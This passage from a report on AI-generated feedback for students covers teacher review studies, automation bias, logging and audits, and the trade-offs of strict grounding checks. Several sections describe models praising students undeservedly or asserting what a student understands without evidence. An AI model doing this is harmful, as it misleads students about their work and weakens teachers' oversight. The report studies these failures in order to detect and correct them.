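When a flagged comment makes a claim about what the student understands, a question is a good replacement. For example, "What do plants use light for?" lets the student supply the missing evidence, but this only works if a teacher or a model reads the reply.

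Regenerating a comment makes sense when it is based on a misreading, as with the Munich comments that used the wrong table, because every sentence may depend on the mistake. If part of the submission never reached the model, regenerating will probably fail in the same way. The platform should then withhold the comment until someone fixes the input, and tell the student about the delay, since some students will assume that no comment means approval.

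Teachers' time is best spent checking claims that a program can't settle and that matter to the student. The table lists suggested responses for practice exercises and graded work. These are based on the likely harm of each mistake, not on trial results.

| Flagged claim | Practice exercise | Graded work |
|---|---|---|
| Praise for effort or character | Delete | Delete |
| Something is missing, but the file conversion may have dropped it | Ask the student to check the upload | A teacher opens the original file |
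| The student understands an idea | Ask a question that tests it | Ask, or have a teacher look at other answers |
| A passage in the work contradicts the claim | Delete, or generate again | Generate again, then a teacher approves |
| The student has a particular misconception | Ask a question that tests it | A teacher decides |
| The student copied the answer | A teacher decides | A teacher decides |

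### How carefully teachers check

*Ten Criteria for Evaluating the Quality, Relevance and Usability of Generative AI* (Yu and Evans), published by the Center for Assessment, a US nonprofit, is a checklist for schools choosing feedback tools. For the first criterion, teachers check whether a tool's comments get the facts right and whether each one "matches what the student actually did". For another, they check whether they can edit feedback before students see it. The first criterion combines factuality with faithfulness, and teachers should judge the two separately. A teacher who knows the subject can often judge the facts from the comment alone, but has to open the student's work to judge the match.

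Teachers often look at the student's work when they review generated comments, at least under observation. In *ValiAssist*, Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues (2026) recorded ten people with teaching experience as they reviewed generated comments on beginners' Python code. Each had 12 minutes, with the code and the comment side by side. The researchers counted 178 validation episodes, each lasting from when a participant engaged with a comment to when they sent it, changed it or moved on. That works out to about 40 seconds per episode.

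In 69.66% of the episodes, participants worked with the student's code as well as the comment. They moved back and forth between the two in 57.87% of episodes and went through the code first in 11.80%. In the remaining 30.34%, they decided what to do with the comment without interacting with the code. They may still have read it, since the researchers tracked cursors, clicks and spoken thoughts but not eye movements. Individual participants moved back and forth in 35% to 91% of their episodes. One participant reported changing comments that "didn't really make sense for the code that was there", but the researchers didn't count the false claims that participants let through.

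*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) analysed what teachers did with 1,349 AI-generated feedback drafts on Tutoria, a platform for short written answers. The 117 teachers sent 77.8% of the drafts unchanged, close to the 76.4% of LearnLM's messages that tutors approved with at most a tiny edit. Fifty-seven teachers never changed a draft, while the most active tenth changed about two thirds of theirs. Some of the 57 may have seen very few drafts, since the number per teacher varied widely.

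Sending a draft unchanged doesn't show that the teacher agreed with it. Borchers and colleagues point out that teachers may have been short of time or found editing too much trouble. Or the drafts may have been good. Teachers on this platform marked each answer as correct, partly correct or incorrect before the model wrote anything, and the model received that mark. Without labels showing which drafts were faulty, researchers can't use the logs to tell these explanations apart.

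Most edits shortened the comment without changing much of its meaning. The average edited draft went from 48 words to 41. A few edits corrected the judgement. One teacher replaced a message that began "Congratulations! You were correct in stating that" with "That's a very generic and incomplete answer." Another kept the verdict that an answer was correct but added a warning about possible plagiarism. That warning is also a claim about the student, and it needs evidence just as much when a teacher writes it.

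The researchers also trained models to predict from a draft's text alone whether a teacher would edit it. Given one edited and one unedited draft, the best model correctly identified the edited one about 75% of the time. A platform could use these predictions to decide which drafts teachers see first, but they reflect teachers' editing habits. Since teachers tended to edit long drafts, the model might show them a long, accurate draft before a short, false one.

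Checking a comment properly takes time because the instructor has to read the student's work. *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback* (Copeland, 2026), an opinion piece by a quality assurance manager at a business school, gives the example of 50 essays of 1,500 words, with 200 words of feedback on each. The instructor reads 75,000 words and writes 10,000. If a model drafts the feedback, the instructor saves the time spent writing but still has to read both the essays and the drafts. An instructor who saves much more time than that has probably stopped reading the essays closely, which is the "minimal instructor-engagement" that Copeland warns about.

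The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that conflicts with it. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. They weren't checking feedback on student work, but the result supports making corrections easy for teachers. A review screen can highlight the flagged claim next to the passage it concerns and let the teacher delete the claim with one click.

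### Turning an edit into a reusable check

ValiAssist, the system that Tang and colleagues built after their observations, is designed to turn a teacher's edit to one student's feedback comment into a rule for the rest of the class. Each rule has a "when" part, which describes the student's code, the comment or both, and a "then" part, which describes the change. In the researchers' example, when the code has severe problems and the comment doesn't mention office hours, the system adds an invitation to attend them.

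The system works through these steps:

1. The teacher edits a comment directly, asks a chatbot to change it, or attaches a note to part of the code or comment.
2. If the edit contains several changes, the system separates them. For each one, GPT-4o proposes candidate rules.
3. The system runs the candidates on the original comment and keeps the one whose result comes closest to the teacher's version, in wording and in meaning.
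4. The teacher accepts, changes or rejects the rule, and can add examples of text that should or shouldn't trigger it. The system warns the teacher if the rule conflicts with an earlier one.
5. The system applies the rule to the other comments and highlights the words that triggered it, so that the teacher can accept or reject each change.

A program checks conditions about exact words or length, while GPT-4o judges conditions about meaning, such as whether the code has "severe problems". A rule against unsupported credit could require the system to remove praise for a loop when the code has no loop.

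To test the rules, two of the researchers made 40 edits and wrote down the purpose of each. They then tried each purpose on six other comments, for a total of 240 cases. The comparison method gave GPT-4o the written purpose, whereas ValiAssist had to infer a rule from the edit. The counts below are estimates from the published rates.

| Method | Comments that needed the change, out of about 129 | False alarms, out of about 111 | Accuracy |
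|---|---|---|---|
| ValiAssist's inferred rule | 89 | 35 | 68% |
| The purpose in plain language | 128 | 82 | 65% |

ValiAssist therefore missed about three in ten of the comments that needed changing. Its revisions of those it correctly identified averaged 4.73 out of 5 for correctness in a sample of 44.

Tang and colleagues then had 16 people with teaching experience use both ValiAssist and a version with plain-language rules. The comments participants approved with ValiAssist met 91% of the participants' own rules, compared with 57% for the other version. When participants were given faulty rules to repair, their repaired rules were right in 77% of test cases with ValiAssist and 32% with the other version. They didn't approve significantly more comments with ValiAssist in the ten minutes they had.

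The plain-language version also produced a clear case of over-reliance. One participant wrote five rules, never went back to them, and kept accepting revisions that broke most of them. The same person checked more carefully with ValiAssist, which asks for an edit first and then shows where the rule applies.

These results measure whether comments followed the teacher's rules, not whether they were true of the student's code. In an earlier study with 12 participants, a third of the 83 rules were about keeping comments short, and about a quarter were about not giving away solutions. The researchers sorted the rules into ten categories, none of them for claims that the code doesn't support. Participants may have seen few such claims, or found each one too specific to need a rule. Either way, a platform can't rely on teachers' edits to produce a general check that comments are supported by the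 student's code, so it should supply one itself.

### The FeedbackWriter trial

The best evidence on how teacher review affects students comes from a trial by Lu and colleagues in a Michigan economics course with 354 undergraduates and 11 teaching assistants. For the first writing assignment, the researchers randomly assigned the assistants, with their sections, to see either FeedbackWriter's suggestions for each rubric item or an almost identical screen without suggestions. The two groups switched for the second assignment. Both had the same rubrics and a bank of comments from earlier semesters.

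Assistants could change everything the model produced. They could move its highlights, reverse its judgement on a rubric item, ask for a new comment, edit the suggested one, reuse an old comment or write their own. The box for the final comment started empty, so no suggestion reached a student unless an assistant added it.

The average score rose from 47% on the first draft to 69% on the revision with suggestions, and from 50% to 67% without them. After adjusting for the first draft and other differences, the researchers put the benefit at 5 percentage points, or about two more rubric items met. They report an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.50, which would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 70th percentile. On a quiz the day after the revision was due, scores averaged 59% with suggestions and 56% without. The adjusted difference was not significant, so the trial does not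 show that suggestions increased learning.

Part of the benefit may have come from students getting more feedback. On first drafts, assistants with suggestions sent an average of 10.5 comments per essay on the first assignment and 15.1 on the second, compared with 6.6 and 7.5 without suggestions. They spent about as long on each essay with suggestions as without.

Across 703 essays, assistants reversed 11.3% of the model's judgements on rubric items and kept the rest. They sent 6,121 comments, about half of which (3,141) used the model's suggestions. They edited 806 comments after inserting a suggestion or an old comment.

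The 88.7% includes judgements that assistants agreed with and any that they didn't check. When an expert scored a separate sample of essays, the model was wrong on 15.4% of items. If that rate held here and every reversal was correct, about 4% of judgements would still be wrong after review, or one or two per essay. This estimate is rough because the expert and the assistants may have applied the rubric differently.

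Interviews with the assistants suggest that undeserved approval is the error most likely to remain after review. The assistants said they made their own judgement before looking at the model's. They found it easy to correct the model when it wrongly said something was missing, because they could look for the passage. They were more worried about undeserved approval. One said, "If it said it was good when it wasn't, I might skip over something." Lu and colleagues therefore suggest making the model err on the side of strictness. For comments that go straight to students, this could produce more false complaints.

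The trial can't show whether review reduced unsupported inference, because the researchers didn't count unsupported claims before or after review, and no group received the model's comments unreviewed. GPT-4.1 rated 97.6% of the feedback written with suggestions as accurate, compared with 96.0% of the feedback written without them, but it didn't score claims about the student's essay separately.

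The main outcome is also a poor way to detect such claims. GPT-4o scored the drafts with the same rubric-based method that had produced the suggestions. If it wrongly counted an item as met in the first draft and the student left that passage alone, it would probably make the same mistake in the revision, and the score would not reveal the error. A false complaint might lead a student to repeat a point they had already made, which wouldn't necessarily lower the score either.

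### Whether students notice

Students can catch some of what teachers miss. In *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, 283 Estonian undergraduates put their weekly essays into a chatbot with a prompt supplied by the course, then wrote a sentence or two on whether the feedback was useful or contained mistakes. GPT-5.4 sorted 2,988 of these responses by main theme. One theme was that the AI had misread the essay or the task, which included overlooking something the student wrote and attributing claims to the student that they hadn't made. This theme was most common on the twelfth of 13 assignments, where it accounted for 19% of responses.

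That peak isn't an error rate, because the students had been asked to look for mistakes and nobody checked whether their complaints were right. Each response also received only one theme, so misreadings mentioned in passing weren't counted. Some students may also have failed to notice when a comment misdescribed their essay because they hadn't written it themselves. A detector labelled 28% of the essays as probably AI-generated and another 12% as mixed.

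Students also seem to look for signs that wouldn't appear in false feedback that sounds grounded in their work. When *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) asked students how they recognise a hallucination, nearly half of their comments mentioned answers that seemed illogical, inconsistent or unexpected, and nearly a fifth mentioned answers that were irrelevant, too general or too long. False feedback such as "You understand how heat affects particles" has none of these signs, because it is short, relevant and what a student hopes to read.

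Over-praise is easier to notice on graded work than on ungraded practice, because students can compare the comment with the grade. In *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), a study in secondary schools, students questioned their scores when a positive comment came with a low grade, and teachers stepped in to explain. Teachers in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) also reported that students examined whether AI evaluations fitted their work.

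A button labelled "I didn't write that" or "I did include this" would make such errors easier to report. Students are likely to report mistaken criticism more often than mistaken praise, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the praise is accurate.

### What to log and audit

To investigate a complaint, a developer needs to know what happened to the comment at each step. The log should keep:

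- the original submission and the exact text that reached the model;
- the model and prompt versions;
- the draft, each flagged claim, the reason for the flag and any evidence span;
- the response to the flag, who or what chose it, and the final comment;
- any later complaint from the student and how the teacher resolved it.

The log should also record which words came from the model, because people can't reliably work this out afterwards. In *AI, Expert or Peer?* (2025), 273 trainee teachers each judged whether a message came from an expert, a peer or a language model. They recognised the model's messages 36% of the time, compared with about 33% expected from guessing. Since the log contains student work, it also needs limits on access and storage. The checklist by Yu and Evans includes questions about who can see such data and how long the company keeps it.

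After release, someone should regularly label a random sample of the comments students received, including those that no check flagged and those that a teacher approved unchanged. They should also sample the deleted claims, because reviewing only the sent comments won't reveal sound remarks that were removed. To test the teachers' review, a developer can add a few comments with planted faults to their queue and block them from release. If teachers approve most of these, their approval offers little protection. When an audit finds a false claim that a student has already read, the student should get a correction.

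### The cost of strictness

A check that removes every claim beyond what the student wrote will also remove useful diagnoses. In *Beyond Score Accuracy*, the models' feedback worked mainly as a checklist. Teachers pointed out missing content about as often as the models did (in 77.7% of their comments, compared with 60 to 89% for the models), but they diagnosed misconceptions much more often. The study used no grounding check, so strict checking didn't cause this difference.

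Some of the difference may come from how the study measured diagnosis. A program searched for wording such as "confus" and "incorrect", so it would miss a diagnosis worded differently. The teachers' comments also averaged 59 words and the models' 23 to 28, which left the models less room to explain an error.

Strict checks would probably push feedback further towards a list of missing points, although nobody appears to have measured this. "You didn't mention density" can be checked by searching the student's answer, but "You think heavier gases are always denser" is an inference about what the student believes, so a strict check is more likely to reject it. If the system regenerates rejected comments until they pass, more of the final comments will be about omissions.

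The loss is easy to underestimate. Suppose 20 of 100 comments contain a diagnosis and 15 of those are right. A check that removes all 20 prevents five false diagnoses and loses 15 true ones. If a right diagnosis does an amount of good b and a wrong one does an amount of harm h, it is worth keeping a diagnosis whose chance of being right is above

h / (b + h)

If a wrong diagnosis does as much harm as a right one does good, a diagnosis is worth keeping when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The check in the example removes diagnoses that are right 75% of the time, which makes sense only if a wrong one does more than three times as much harm as a right one does good. That might be true if the diagnosis leads to a month of remedial lessons, but it is unlikely if it leads to one practice question.

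A strict check can still allow comments that point out an error. "5m + 2 doesn't equal 7m" is grounded in the algebra student's answer, and so is showing where the step went wrong. Explaining why the student made the mistake is riskier. A check can keep the comment about the error and replace the explanation with a question, such as "What does the m stand for here?" To see whether a check removes too many correct diagnoses, a developer can have people count them in a sample of comments before and after it runs.

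Gohr, Lawn and colleagues (2026), who designed a mathematics assistant at Imperial College London, set the goal in *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* that feedback "should not be authoritative when the system has no reason to be sure". The system should preferably say so if it doesn't understand a question, can't solve it or can't tell whether a proof is correct.

In one of their stress tests, a student's solution to a puzzle about population growth assumed steady, predictable growth. GPT-5's feedback praised that reasoning and suggested corrections to the arithmetic. The researchers judged that the assumption was wrong for the problem and that GPT-5 had missed this completely. A student who followed the advice would have fixed the arithmetic in a solution that still couldn't work.

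But Gohr and colleagues also found that telling the model to write as a clear, supportive teaching assistant who doesn't hedge gave students more to act on than a neutral or very cautious voice. The two findings are compatible if the system hedges only on the claim it can't support and is direct about everything else. It could write to the student who described candy dissolving in three dishes: "You described how much dissolves at each temperature. I can't tell from this what you think the particles are doing. What happens to them when the water gets hotter?"

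Gohr and colleagues' goal concerns doubt about the mathematics, and this example extends it to doubt about the student. It keeps the diagnostic purpose that a strict check would remove, because the student's reply may reveal the misconception. It also shows a teacher where to look. A system could still overuse the phrase when a definite comment is justified, so a developer should track how often it appears and have people check whether the student's work really left the matter open.
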